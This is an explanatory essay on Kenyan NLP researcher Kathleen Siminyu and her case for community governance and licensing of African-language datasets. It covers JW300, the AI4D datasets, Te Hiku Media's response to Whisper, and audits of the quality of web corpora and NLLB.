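# Kathleen Siminyu on community data governance and who benefits from African AI

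## Building African-language datasets and asking for permission, 2019–2021

Kathleen Siminyu is a Kenyan researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that builds tools for text and speech, such as translation and speech recognition. Much of her work on African languages has gone into building the collections of text and recorded speech that such tools need. That work led her to an argument about data governance, the rules on who may decide how people collect, share and use data, and who answers for it. After several years in which she and her colleagues had to ask for permission to use text in African languages, and often did not get it, Siminyu came to argue that the communities whose languages go into these collections should decide how others use them and should share in whatever the data earns.

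Siminyu studied mathematics and computer science, then worked as a data scientist for a telecommunications company in Nairobi. The company's products included text messaging, and she noticed there how few digital tools supported African languages, she told the hosts of Practical AI's podcast series *AI in Africa*. She also started the Nairobi Women in Machine Learning and Data Science group when few universities offered AI courses, according to O' Nascimento in *Reclaiming AI for Africa*, a listener's report of her lecture in Linz. In 2017 she attended the first Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African summer school in machine learning, and she helped organise the next two. She became regional coordinator of AI4D (Artificial Intelligence for Development) and helped direct research money from Canada's International Development Research Centre to African AI communities. She is now a researcher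 at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a trustee of the Indaba and a director of the foundation behind Masakhane, a pan-African network of language-technology researchers. Her experience of building open datasets drew her to questions of governance and licensing, according to her DAIR profile, *Kathleen Siminyu*.

### Why the work began with data

An NLP system learns from examples, and a dataset is an organised collection of them. The most useful kind for translation is a parallel corpus, which pairs each sentence in one language with its translation in another. Many of these exist for English and French. Most African languages are "low-resource", meaning little digital text or speech is available to train models on, however many people speak them.

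Many African languages have little text online relative to their number of speakers. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, a Masakhane paper that Siminyu co-authored, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) counted 59,038 Wikipedia articles in Kiswahili for about 98 million speakers, 1,487 in Igbo for 27 million, and none in Luo for 4.2 million. They note that colonial governments imprisoned authors for writing novels in their own languages, and that many would-be writers today lack a suitable keyboard. Because there is little to read online, there is little demand for more, so few people write any. Existing texts can also be hard to find because, as Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Masakhane*, some are in closed journals and private collections that nobody has digitised. African languages still make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a web corpus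 of over four billion documents, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026).

Siminyu ran into the shortage when she planned a competition for AI4D. She and her co-organisers first wanted entrants to build language models, but realised that nobody would have enough text to train the models or enough labelled examples to test them. They made it a competition to create datasets instead. On the podcast she called having to create data first "a blessing and a curse, but mostly a curse". Labelling text is an easy way for beginners to join a project, but she would have preferred to get on with the research.

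### Copyright and open licences

Existing text is usually under copyright, which lets its author, or whoever has acquired the author's rights, control how it is copied and distributed. Copyright covers particular articles or recordings, not the language itself. A researcher who gathers sentences from a news website is copying the publisher's articles, and needs the publisher's permission or an exception in the law.

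An open licence lets anyone reuse a work on stated terms without asking the owner. Creative Commons writes the best-known ones. With its CC0 tool, owners waive their rights as completely as the law allows, so anyone may use the work for any purpose without giving credit. A non-commercial licence lets people copy and adapt the work if they credit its creator and make no commercial use of it. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, doubt that the non-commercial condition leaves an owner much to sell, because data is hard to trace once someone has trained a model on it. Only the owner can waive rights or grant a licence, and this limit decided the largest dispute of these years.

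### JW300

Two researchers in Europe, Agić and Vulić (2019), released *JW300*, a corpus that seemed to solve the data problem for many languages at once. They scraped (downloaded by program) all the publications on jw.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The corpus covered 343 languages and held about 109 million sentences. Translations of the same article shared an identifying number, so software could pair the articles and then match their sentences, which gave around 100,000 parallel sentences for an average pair of languages. Agić and Vulić offered the corpus for all non-commercial use. They read the website's terms as very close to a Creative Commons non-commercial licence, and on their conference poster they gave the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish".

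Masakhane grew from the JW300 corpus. Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus had trained translation models for South African languages, and at the 2019 Indaba in Nairobi they presented the work with a notebook, a document that combines runnable code with instructions. A newcomer entered a language code, and the notebook prepared the JW300 text and trained a model on a free Google processor. Siminyu recalled that this took an hour or two and often produced the first benchmark for the language. The notebook offered 101 African languages, and Siminyu trained models for Kenyan ones. Orife and colleagues reported that by February 2020 Masakhane had 144 participants from 17 African countries and results for 28 languages.

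The network also changed who counted as an author. Orife and colleagues listed their names in random order after the symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic and stood for the whole community. The participatory research paper had more than 40 authors, and in her Linz lecture Siminyu stressed that it credited native speakers who had annotated and evaluated translations as well as the people who wrote the code. Authorship gave the speakers a publication, which can help a career, but no authority over JW300.

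The models were worse than their scores suggested. Eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations, mostly of a COVID-19 survey and TED talks, and Nekoto and colleagues compared the results using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The Igbo model scored 35 on JW300 text but 12 on the survey, and the Nigerian Pidgin model fell from 23 to 3, though the Yoruba model rose from 39 to 86. The drops are worse than they look, because the survey references were the models' own output after correction, which should have raised the scores. Siminyu spoke of the "biblification" of systems, which used religious words where nobody would in conversation.

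JW300 was mostly magazine prose by a religious publisher, and the text's current owner is the Watch Tower Bible and Tract Society of Pennsylvania, in the United States. Agić and Vulić, who built the dataset, state that the vast majority of the text came from two magazines, *Awake!* and *Watchtower*, on a wide range of topics. They treat the Bible as a separate, smaller resource, and *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) also lists the two separately. Siminyu, however, described JW300 on the podcast as a product of Bible translation, and Okorie and Marivate call it "translations of biblical texts".

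As the project gained attention, its organisers decided to take legal advice. Hackett, in an article for the library organisation EIFL about a January 2023 conference in South Africa, reports that Masakhane approached the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) in Nairobi. CIPIT found a copyright notice on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website that expressly barred text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of text in bulk. It asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and the owner declined. Siminyu said at the conference that the answer was "a blatant no", even after a plea and evidence of the good the work had done.

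The order of events is hard to establish. A later case study, *Masakhane*, dates the legal audit to 2023, which cannot be right if Siminyu's earlier account is. On the podcast, where she spoke of 2022 as the year ahead, she said that the organisation had already pulled the dataset from the internet, saying it had not known of the corpus or given permission. By then Masakhane had been asking for permission for many months and was still waiting. In *JW300 usage allowed ?*, from March 2021, AkashPB (2021), a contestant in an AI4D competition, was already confused because another AI4D contest had banned the data. Most likely, the organisation withdrew the dataset by the end of 2021 and gave its final refusal between then and the conference. The Linz report puts the refusal before the withdrawal, but the podcast is closer to the events.

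It is also unclear whether Agić and Vulić simply misread the terms. A website can allow non-commercial reuse of its articles and still forbid scraping of the whole site, and neither Hackett nor the case study gives the date of the ban. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026), an audit of more than twenty families of African-language corpora, nevertheless classifies JW300 as outright prohibited.

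Whether Masakhane could have carried on without permission depends on the country, CIPIT's acting director, Melissa Omino, told the conference. A researcher in the United States might rely on fair use, a flexible exception to copyright. Kenya has a narrower exception called fair dealing, and Ghana, according to Hackett, has no exception of that kind. PIJIP, an intellectual property programme at American University, reports a more hopeful view from copyright academics, who hold that every copyright law in the world has at least one exception for research or a similar purpose. But website terms can act as a contract that forbids what copyright would allow. European Union law overrides such terms for research organisations, while most African countries have no clear rule. Masakhane had members in many countries working on one dataset, and Siminyu asked in Linz how anyone could give a researcher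 in Burundi one answer and a colleague in Kenya another.

Masakhane stopped using JW300, though the models trained on it still exist. Other researchers looked for text that no owner could withdraw. *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos, 2022) describes a corpus of news from Voice of America, which is in the public domain because US government employees produce it. The corpus held more text than Wikipedia in Hausa, Shona, Somali and several other African languages, but most of it was not parallel text, so it could not replace JW300 for translation.

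### The AI4D African Language Program

Siminyu had been working on another answer, paying Africans to build new datasets, partly because of the religious slant of JW300. The programme began with a dataset competition on Zindi, an African data science platform. In *AI4D*, Siminyu, Freshia and colleagues (2020) describe how judges scored each entry with the help of a datasheet, on which entrants recorded where their data came from and how they had collected it. Variety of sources carried the most weight, at 30% of the marks, followed by size, and no criterion dealt with copyright.

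In the first five months, 270 people registered. Participants took most of their text from the most accessible sources, such as news websites, religious texts, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A sample datasheet for an English–Yoruba dataset lists 2,700 proverbs from a Twitter account and 812 sentences from a film on YouTube. The dataset's makers planned to release everything under a "Creative Commons license", but left blank the question about whether third parties had restricted the data. Siminyu and her co-authors wrote that someone would have to assess the copyright position thoroughly before publication.

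In *AI4D*, Siminyu, Kalipe and colleagues (2021) report that two rounds of the competition brought 52 submissions in 15 languages. They then invited nine teams to a paid fellowship of three to four months, and used the finished datasets in further competitions to build models. The fellows' work included translation data for Ewe, Fongbe, Yoruba, Luganda, Twi and South Africa's official languages, recorded speech in Wolof, and labelled text in Tunisian Arabizi, Chichewa and Kiswahili. The fellowship earned Siminyu a place on the 2022 Innovators Under 35 list, and the citation, *Kathleen Siminyu* (2022), gives the number of open-source datasets as nine.

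The 2021 paper addresses permission only in one footnote, attached to a passage on articles that teams took from online media and blogs for translation. According to the footnote, the teams always sought and obtained consent before collecting the articles. This was a real but limited advance on the first competition, because the footnote covers only publishers and bloggers, and the paper includes no similar assurance for the social media posts it also lists as a source.

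Consent was also hard to get. Many writers and organisations that publish in African languages have little online presence, so the teams could not find anyone to ask. Even when they found a contact, getting permission was difficult, and they had to accept delays or give up the source. Some data holders had had little contact with academic research and grew suspicious of the sudden interest. The fellows also could not always pay fairly. Actors abandoned speech recordings partway through, which the paper attributes largely to fees that were too low for the amount of work.

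### What media owners asked for

News organisations hold some of the best text in African languages, and in a lecture in Linz Siminyu described how two of them responded to requests to use it. O' Nascimento's report of the lecture, the source for both accounts, does not name the companies or give dates. A South African broadcaster refused access to its multilingual news archives, even for purely academic use, because of commercial concerns. A private media company in Kenya responded warmly at first, then asked for $30,000 for 8,000 sentences of scraped content ($3.75 each). The two sides settled on $5,000 (about 63 cents each), only to let the researchers publish the work.

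Okorie and Marivate partly support the South African story. They describe requests to the country's public broadcaster for language data. The broadcaster replied that models trained on the data could be commercialised, so licensing arrangements had to come first. O' Nascimento instead describes a flat refusal, though the two accounts may concern different requests. The broadcaster's worry was reasonable, because a dataset released openly for research can end up in a commercial product, and a broadcaster that gives away its archive has no obvious way to get paid later.

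This history complicates the argument Siminyu would go on to make. Strict ownership stood in the way of African researchers who wanted to work on African languages, even though it can seem like the remedy when outsiders take language data too freely. The owners were publishers and broadcasters, and speakers of Luo or Fon had no say when Agić and Vulić copied the magazines or when the Jehovah's Witnesses refused permission. Anyone who wants to give a language community the power to refuse has to explain who would use that power on its behalf, and why it would do less damage to research than the publisher's refusal did. The problem also applies to Masakhane's own beginnings, because the notebook would have had no text in most of its 101 languages if Agić and Vulić had asked in 2019 and received the same answer.

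## The case for community ownership and licensing, 2022

By early 2022 Siminyu was a machine learning fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, helping to build a collection of recorded speech in Kiswahili. In two public conversations that February and March, she argued that communities should decide the terms on which others use data in their languages. Both times she was answering a question and spoke briefly, so anyone assessing the argument has to piece it together and fill in some steps.

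### Three licences and two kinds of ownership

A host of Practical AI asked Siminyu how speakers of neglected languages could get involved. She advised them to build datasets and then think about licensing. Well-resourced researchers take what they want from the web without asking, she said, while language communities and junior researchers work hard to create a dataset, and others often publish from it first. She suggested three sets of terms. A community could allow academic use and forbid commercial use. It could withhold the dataset until its own members could build tools with it. Or, if it had 100,000 speakers and nobody had cared about their language before, it could reserve control over every tool built from the data. Without such terms, she warned, people with more money or skill could "swoop in", build tools and sell them to the communities that had done the work.

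*Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time* (Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues, 2023) is an edited transcript of the second conversation, an online panel at Stanford University. The moderator, Toussaint Nothias, asked whether campaigning for more languages also helps to push data collection into every part of life. Siminyu replied that anyone who encourages speakers to build datasets should also teach them what ownership can mean, such as a share of the returns when someone profits from the data, or a say over which applications people build with it. She also wanted people to have the right to opt out of living surrounded by AI and constant connection.

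Sharing revenue with a community is separate from giving it control. A company could pay royalties on a tool that the speakers detest, and a community could veto bad uses without earning anything from good ones. It is also unclear what opting out would mean. A person who withdraws a recording still lives among systems built with neighbours' recordings. If the whole community refuses the technology, it also refuses on behalf of members who wanted it.

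### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

On the panel, Siminyu gave the example of the Māori of New Zealand, who had recorded their language to preserve it. The more they recorded, she said, the more interest they drew from companies that wanted to profit from it. She admired how clear they were that the data was theirs.

Much of this work comes from Te Hiku Media, a non-profit radio station in the far north of New Zealand. The station's own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), explains that it belongs to five iwi (tribes) and that a 2013 meeting of elders and other native speakers set its digital direction. Te Hiku wanted to put its archive online, partly for the 84% of tribe members who live elsewhere. It built its own platform because uploading the recordings to Google's or Facebook's services would have given those companies rights over them.

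The archive also needed transcripts, and few people knew the language well enough to write them, so Te Hiku decided to train a speech recogniser. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), Te Hiku offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most sentences. In ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours, and the first model was 86% accurate.

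Companies wanted such recordings too. A language technology company offered speakers of Indigenous languages $45 to $90 an hour, according to *Lend Me Your Voice* (2023), an episode of Mozilla's IRL podcast. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a US translation company that asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings. Te Hiku's team saw the request as data theft. The station's leaders, Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, compared selling language products to Māori with taking their land and selling it back to them.

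Te Hiku wrote its own licence and named it after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Anyone who wants access has to respect Māori values, stay within what contributors consented to, and pass any benefit back to Māori. Te Hiku describes itself as a guardian and told contributors that they still owned their audio, so Siminyu's word "ownership" doesn't quite fit. It does not release the data openly because it says most Indigenous people lack the resources to take advantage of open-source technology. When the Pulitzer Center article appeared in April 2022, no other organisation had used the licence, and it was unclear how Te Hiku could enforce it.

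In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku's competition had gathered. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), Te Hiku's team asked where the recordings had come from and who had given anyone the right to build on them, neither of which OpenAI had disclosed.

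Whisper showed the limit of a licence like Te Hiku's, which governs only one collection. A company that finds the same language elsewhere on the web doesn't need to ask for that collection. Holding the data back still gave Te Hiku an advantage. Mahelona told IRL that Whisper's Māori was poor until Te Hiku trained it further on its own carefully checked recordings, after which it outperformed Te Hiku's earlier model. Te Hiku had also built its first recogniser on open-source software from Mozilla, so it kept its data closed while benefiting from other people's decisions to publish their work. This is consistent with its reasoning about unequal resources, but it would not work if everyone did the same.

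The episode also showed that an opt-out does little once a company has trained a model. In mmitchell, *Māori language governance & removal*, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked for a version of Whisper trained without the Māori data. Someone replied that the request was on the page of an English-only version. Even if OpenAI had retrained the multilingual version, people who had already downloaded it would have kept their copies.

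### Testing the argument

Siminyu never set her reasoning out formally. It runs roughly like this:

1. Speakers do the work of building the dataset.
2. Speakers live with the consequences of whatever others build from it.
3. If the dataset is open to everyone, richer outsiders can build tools first and sell them back to the speakers.
4. People who do the work and live with the consequences should have a say over the data and a share of what it earns.
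5. So the language community should set the terms of use.

In *Creating community-driven datasets*, Krewer (2023) reviewed three East African projects on Common Voice, the Mozilla platform Siminyu worked for, and called recording and checking sentences repetitive, time-consuming and tedious. Contributors might get snacks, mobile data or a small prize, but Siminyu told IRL that her programme did not pay them. People often asked if it would, because they assumed that anyone working in AI made a lot of money.

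However, work gives a claim to the people who did it, and they are a small part of a language community. Krewer puts the minimum for a good voice dataset at 1,000 speakers, while as many as 200 million people speak Kiswahili. Contributors are usually young, urban men who are comfortable with technology. Funders such as the German government and the Gates Foundation also supported the projects, so they have earned a share too if effort and money earn one. Siminyu needs a further idea to extend the claim to everyone who speaks the language. She told the Pulitzer Center that "regardless of how widely spoken they are, languages belong to a people". This is a claim about heritage, and she did not say how it leads to rights over particular recordings.

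The consequences are a better reason to give the whole community a say, because they affect people who made no recordings. Siminyu said on the panel that when someone uses a language to build a financial service, its speakers gain access to that service, but they are also the ones harmed if someone uses it to build something harmful. She gave no example of harm, but according to Krewer, contributors in Kenya often asked where their voices were going, and some feared misuse because mobile companies there had started to develop electronic signatures based on voiceprints. Sabelo Mhlambi, another panellist, argued that the more companies learn about African languages, the better they can monitor the people who speak them.

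Exposure to harm justifies a say in how data is used, but it has little to do with who should profit. It is as much a reason for laws as for licences. A law against voice surveillance would bind a phone company that had recorded its own customers, whereas a dataset's licence would not.

The weakest premise is that companies will sell the data back. Siminyu did not name an African dataset that had been sold back this way, and the Māori cases were mostly about companies trying to get data. Buying a useful product in one's own language is also not obviously harmful if the alternative is no product. Mhlambi argued more carefully that Africans may benefit from such services, but others keep most of the money. Whisper does not fit the premise well, since OpenAI gave the model away. Te Hiku's complaint about Whisper concerned consent and competition from a far richer company.

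### What each licence protects and costs

Some African datasets already used the mildest of Siminyu's three options. *BembaSpeech* (2021) describes more than 24 hours of speech in Bemba, a Zambian language, recorded by 17 people. The dataset's makers let researchers use it under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. Such a licence does not address Siminyu's complaint that better-resourced researchers publish first, because those researchers can use the data too. It also prevents local start-ups from using the data commercially unless the owner makes a separate deal. Earlier in the same podcast, Siminyu had said she wanted Masakhane to do more for members who hoped to start companies.

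Withholding a dataset until the community can build with it would give local developers a head start, but speakers would go without the tools in the meantime, and somebody would have to judge when the community was ready. It could also cut developers off from help. Siminyu recalled that a researcher at Google Translate came to about 90% of Masakhane's activities and helped debug her first models. She suggested that researchers with money for a dataset should hire native speakers who are also junior researchers and involve them in the analysis afterwards, which would shorten the wait.

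Reserving control over every tool gives a community both a share of the benefits and a say in decisions, but it is the most expensive option. Someone has to vet requests, negotiate payments, look for breaches and perhaps go to court. Te Hiku Media has staff, the backing of five tribes and, according to its 2022 slide deck, $15 million in funding. A community of 100,000 speakers without such an organisation might have rights it could not use. It would also have less bargaining power if companies could easily find similar data elsewhere, as they can with Kiswahili speech. Whoever controls data can also refuse everyone access to it, as African researchers had learned from JW300.

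### Recommending Common Voice

Mozilla, Siminyu's employer, offered none of these options. In the same podcast answer, just before she turned to licensing, she recommended its Common Voice platform to language communities. Volunteers there read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings, so a community does not need its own recording tools or storage. But Mozilla released the recordings under CC0, which places no conditions on their use. Krewer found that some communities wanted stricter terms, both to reward local contributors and to limit use by global companies, but they could only accept CC0 or leave. Krewer interviewed Siminyu for the review but does not say who held this view.

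Mahelona's criticism was much harsher. In the Te Hiku Media slides, he compared people who took artefacts for museums in the 18th century to people who put data in Common Voice in the 21st, and concluded that "Open doesn't always work for us".

Siminyu had good reason to value open data. While working in telecommunications, she wanted to screen text messages for incitement in an election year, but no existing tool could handle Kiswahili. An open dataset would have let her build one, but a dataset withheld by its owners might not have helped her. She told IRL that Common Voice mattered because anyone could build on it, including the communities themselves.

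She was also open about what it lacked, telling the Pulitzer Center that it would be great to be able to promise contributors a say in how others use a dataset. Mozilla had begun in 2021 to explore a licence closer to Te Hiku's, and Common Voice later ran a licence pilot. It would therefore be unfair to call her a hypocrite, but anyone who followed her advice in 2022 would have taken the steps in the wrong order. Once Mozilla had released a recording under CC0, nobody could add conditions to the copies already circulating. A community that wanted one of her three licences had to decide before it started recording, and then record somewhere other than Common Voice.

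The other panellists disagreed about openness. Mhlambi thought opening language data to the whole world was dangerous, because language is "secret and intimate" and nobody can tell how large corporations will misuse it. Nanjala Nyabola had worked with linguists and artists to create Kiswahili words for ideas such as surveillance and data protection, printed them on playing cards and given the cards away. Nyabola accepted that the world treats African countries as sources of raw material, but thought money was a large part of the problem because it makes people compete when they should collaborate and favours languages with commercial value over those about to disappear.

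Nyabola's objection is a stronger argument against giving communities a share of the returns than against giving them a say in how data is used. It also applies only partly to speech data. Anyone who can read a card benefits from it, but a speech dataset is most useful to people with computing power and engineers, which is why Te Hiku kept its own closed.

### Who speaks for Kiswahili

By March 2022 the Kiswahili dataset held 655 hours of speech, and the team wanted between 1,000 and 2,000 within a year. A year later Krewer counted 900 hours. Speech recognisers tend to do badly with voices that are rare in their training data, so Siminyu's colleague Rebecca Ryakitimbo led a plan to recruit more women, and the team worked with linguists to cover more dialects.

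Siminyu explained to the panel why dialects were a sensitive subject. Kiswahili has 23 known dialects, and missionaries alone decided which would become the standard. Each group argued for the dialect spoken where it worked. They settled on Kiunguja, found its vocabulary too small and added to it, again without involving the Swahili people. Schools then taught the standard language and corrected native speakers for the way they talked at home. Some of the other dialects are now close to extinction.

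The linguists identified the most widely used dialects and did fieldwork to produce texts in them. Recordings of these texts would form small subsets that developers could use to check whether a recogniser did worse for some speakers and to adapt it to a particular area. At the time of the panel, the team had not trained any models. Many contributors had told the team that they did not speak standard Kiswahili, which justified the extra work. But better coverage of a dialect does not give its speakers any authority over the dataset.

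It is unclear which people Kiswahili belongs to. Siminyu said on the podcast that native speakers on the coast regard everyone else who speaks it, herself included, as "off-country" speakers. The owners could be the coastal Swahili or the far larger number of people who learned the language at school or work. A developer in Nairobi might want the data open to all, while a family on the coast might not want anyone to record its dialect. Siminyu also feared that Kiswahili could crowd out smaller African languages as European languages had done, so a strong Kiswahili authority could threaten those smaller languages.

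Existing institutions are the obvious candidates to sign a licence. Siminyu's team approached language boards and university departments, and the Luganda project in Uganda partnered with the Buganda Kingdom. But official guardians of a language have their own ideas about what belongs in it. Nyabola's teacher at a Catholic school refused to teach the Kiswahili word for sex, and pupils could leave believing that the language had no word for it.

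Māori projects can turn to the tribes for guardianship. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Keegan, who developed another Māori voice model, wants the three iwi (tribes) of the woman whose voice it uses to be the model's guardians. Kiswahili, which people speak in at least 11 countries, has no comparable body.

An audience member asked the panel what should happen when a community is large and its members disagree. Mhlambi's approach was to start from a widely shared philosophy, *ubuntu*, and check the work with African organisations. Nick Couldry wanted to move decisions closer to communities, and Claudia Magallanes Blanco said that change had to come from within them. Siminyu does not answer the question in the transcript, and nobody on the panel proposed a way to settle a dispute. The Common Voice projects had no settled procedure either. Krewer found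 that local language communities did not necessarily have rules for governing themselves and did not know how they were supposed to replace their coordinators.

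## From inclusion to control, 2023–2025

By 2023 large technology companies had released models that covered dozens of African languages, which weakened the complaint that AI left those languages out. Siminyu began to focus more on who builds such systems and who decides what they are for.

### Asking the people who build the tools

In *Consultative engagement of stakeholders toward a roadmap for African language technologies* (2023), Siminyu, Abbott and colleagues set out to learn how language technology might affect different groups of Africans. They listed everyone with a stake in it, including refugees, people who cannot read and people without internet access, and asked the Masakhane community to comment on the list. Siminyu and Jade Abbott then interviewed 12 people in English, for about an hour each. The published findings cover only people who help make the technology, such as journalists,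 translators, dataset curators, engineers and entrepreneurs.

The team merged the interviews into "personas", composite characters with some fictionalised details. This makes the findings hard to weigh, because a reader cannot tell whether an opinion came from one curator or all of them. Most interviewees also became co-authors and helped edit the text, which gave them credit for what they knew.

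The curators made the strongest demand, that the speakers of a language should decide what content represents them, which tools others build from it, who builds those tools and when to delete the content. They also wanted regulators to require anyone gathering such content to first take training and hold workshops with speakers. Under the heading "The duality of open datasets", Siminyu and colleagues repeat her earlier warning that rich outsiders gain most from open data, and give Facebook as their example.

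Two of the paper's 12 recommendations deal directly with data governance. One is a toolkit and workshop to teach dataset curators ethical practice. The other is licensing and funding to support legal cases against non-African corporations that use open African data. Neither would give speakers the power the curators asked for. The legal cases also depend on the licensing being in place first, because a company that follows the terms of a permissive open licence has not breached it. The proposal covers only non-African companies, although an African company could treat contributors just as badly.

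Interviewees also complained that official language boards, the obvious candidates to sign a licence, sometimes act as gatekeepers and slow the creation of new terms.

### Lower in the stack

Inclusion is "not a patch you put at the end", Siminyu said in a press release about the paper, *A roadmap to help AI technologies speak African languages* (2023). After winning one of Mozilla's Rise25 awards, she said in All Tech Is Human's *Mozilla’s 2024 Rise25 Honoree Interview* that many attempts at inclusion are superficial because they come at the higher levels of the technology stack. A voice assistant sits near the top of this stack, with a trained model beneath it and datasets, keyboards and character sets further down. A company that adds Luo to its assistant changes only the upper layers. Siminyu wanted investment that would let societies at the margins work out which foundational technologies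 they could build themselves.

According to O' Nascimento, Siminyu's Linz lecture gave the example of Ge'ez, a script for several Ethiopian and Eritrean languages. It has more than 300 characters, and current keyboards and operating systems handle it poorly. Over time this can change how people write, and a translation app built on top of those systems does not fix the problem.

Foundational work is slow and expensive, however, and it still requires choosing which speakers to serve. Siminyu told the same audience that native speakers of Kiswahili dialects, schooled in the standard language, found it unnatural to write in their own dialects. A community that builds its own tools has to decide whether to support the dialect people speak at home or the standard they are used to writing.

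In the Rise25 interview, Siminyu also described a better future in more individual terms than she had used in her 2022 argument. She wanted technology to offer simple, explicit choices so that each person could keep control of their own experience, but terms set by a whole community may not allow that.

### Builders and subjects

According to her DAIR Institute profile, Siminyu aims to find governance and licensing models that return "maximum benefit" to the communities of "dataset builders and subjects". Builders collect, record, translate or label the data, and subjects are the people it describes or whose words and voices it contains. Someone who records sentences for Common Voice is both. In a corpus of social media posts, the builders and subjects are different people. The annotators have chosen to take part, but the people who wrote the posts may never hear of the corpus.

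The interests of a dataset's builders and its subjects can conflict. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) describes a project in Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo, three Kenyan languages that were the research team's home languages. A grant paid small stipends to contributors and monthly salaries to the leads who recruited them and checked their work. Builders like these generally gain when many people use a dataset, because reuse brings citations and further grants. A subject may want the dataset used less, or want a recording deleted, which makes the dataset worth less to its builders. If a bank offered a good price for recordings to train a voice-identification system, the builders might want to sell and the people on the recordings might not.

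No licence can give both groups the maximum at once, so somebody has to decide whose wishes come first. Most Dholuo speakers neither built the dataset nor appear in it. Siminyu argued earlier that they should have a say because they live with the consequences, but the phrase "builders and subjects" does not clearly include them.

### Testing the charge of "performative inclusion"

Siminyu's sharpest criticism of technology companies comes from the Linz lecture. O' Nascimento does not date the lecture, but 2024 or 2025 is most likely, because Siminyu was in the city for the S+T+ARTS Prize Africa deliberations, already worked at DAIR and had a new data licence to present. She reportedly accused the companies of "performative inclusion". Her examples were OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a translation model for about 200 languages released in 2022. She also reportedly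 said that the goal was to "build systems of our own". Both phrases come from a listener's reflection, so they may not be her exact words, though the second fits what she said in the Rise25 interview.

Part of her evidence came from an audit of text gathered automatically from the web. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) examined 205 single-language portions of five large public datasets. O' Nascimento calls it a Masakhane audit, but many of the researchers worked at Google. Fifty-one volunteers, together proficient in about 70 languages, checked up to 100 random lines from each portion. They marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all, and also marked wrong translations in parallel text.

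The reviewers found no correct sentences in 15 of the 205 portions, and in 87 fewer than half the sentences were usable. Portions in African languages were among the worst, including those in Bambara, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Shona, Somali and Wolof. Much of the "Shona" in one dataset was Kinyarwanda, and much of its "Hawaiian" was Twi, a Ghanaian language. In JW300, the corpus Masakhane had started with, the supposed translations from English into Zambian Sign Language were English sentences paired with copies of themselves.

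Developers had missed these problems partly because of how they averaged quality across languages. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 72% of the sentences in mC4, one of the five datasets, were correct when every language had equal weight, but 93% were correct when languages were weighted by number of sentences, so that English and a few other large languages dominated. They warned of "representation washing", in which a long list of languages gives a sense of progress that the data does not justify.

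The error rates are rough because the auditors chose many of the smallest languages, and some volunteers used dictionaries to check languages they did not speak. The audit shows that Siminyu's suspicion was reasonable, but it came out before NLLB and Whisper, so it does not show that either system is bad.

In *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru tested NLLB itself. They had an interest in the result, since Asmelash Teka Hadgu co-founded Lesan, a translation start-up for languages of the Horn of Africa, Paul Azunre works at Ghana NLP, which makes the translator Khaya, and Timnit Gebru founded DAIR, where Siminyu works. They found that only 1.2% of NLLB's Amharic sentences, 2% of its Tigrinya and 3.2% of its Afaan Oromo were in another language, so the language mix-ups from the earlier audit were largely absent. They objected instead to machine-translated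 text, because about a fifth of the Amharic sentences with a known web source came from eight sites that they concluded had no Amharic written by people and had run their pages through a translator.

They also compared translation to and from Twi. NLLB has separate settings for two Twi dialects, Asante and Akuapem. The scores are BLEU scores, where higher is better.

| System | English to Twi, everyday | English to Twi, news | Twi to English, everyday | Twi to English, news |
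|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaya | 15.2 | 8.5 | 29.7 | 8.3 |
| Google Translate | 15.6 | 8.6 | 28.0 | 18.4 |
| NLLB, Asante | 1.7 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| NLLB, Akuapem | 8.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.4 |

NLLB did very badly on everyday sentences, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's announcement of "high-quality results" in 55 African languages. But Hadgu and colleagues tested one of the smallest versions of the model, and the everyday sentences came from a dataset that Azunre had helped to build. The table is also poor evidence that local developers beat large companies, since Google matched Khaya on everyday sentences and scored far higher on news translated into English.

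### How well AI serves African languages now

Coverage of African languages has kept growing since the lecture. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI and insights on data scaling* describes progress in translation and speech, with large models supporting more African languages. But *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025) found that a few languages have far more resources than the rest, and that researchers need more text originally written in African languages rather than translated into them.

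Nobody can say how well AI models handle most African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* puts every African language outside FLORES-200 in the group that needs foundational support. FLORES-200 is a set of test sentences Meta commissioned for NLLB, a project that covered 55 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Developers working in the others usually have no standard translation test to run. In May 2026, *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox*, published in dsup, the newsletter of Vukosi Marivate's research group, called this an "evaluation crisis" for African AI.

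The tests that do exist may overstate how well models would handle, for example, a conversation in Addis Ababa. Hadgu and colleagues found Amharic sentences in FLORES-200 whose English versions were identical to Google Translate's output. They also found names such as Harvard Law School and Trafalgar Square, but almost none from the Horn of Africa.

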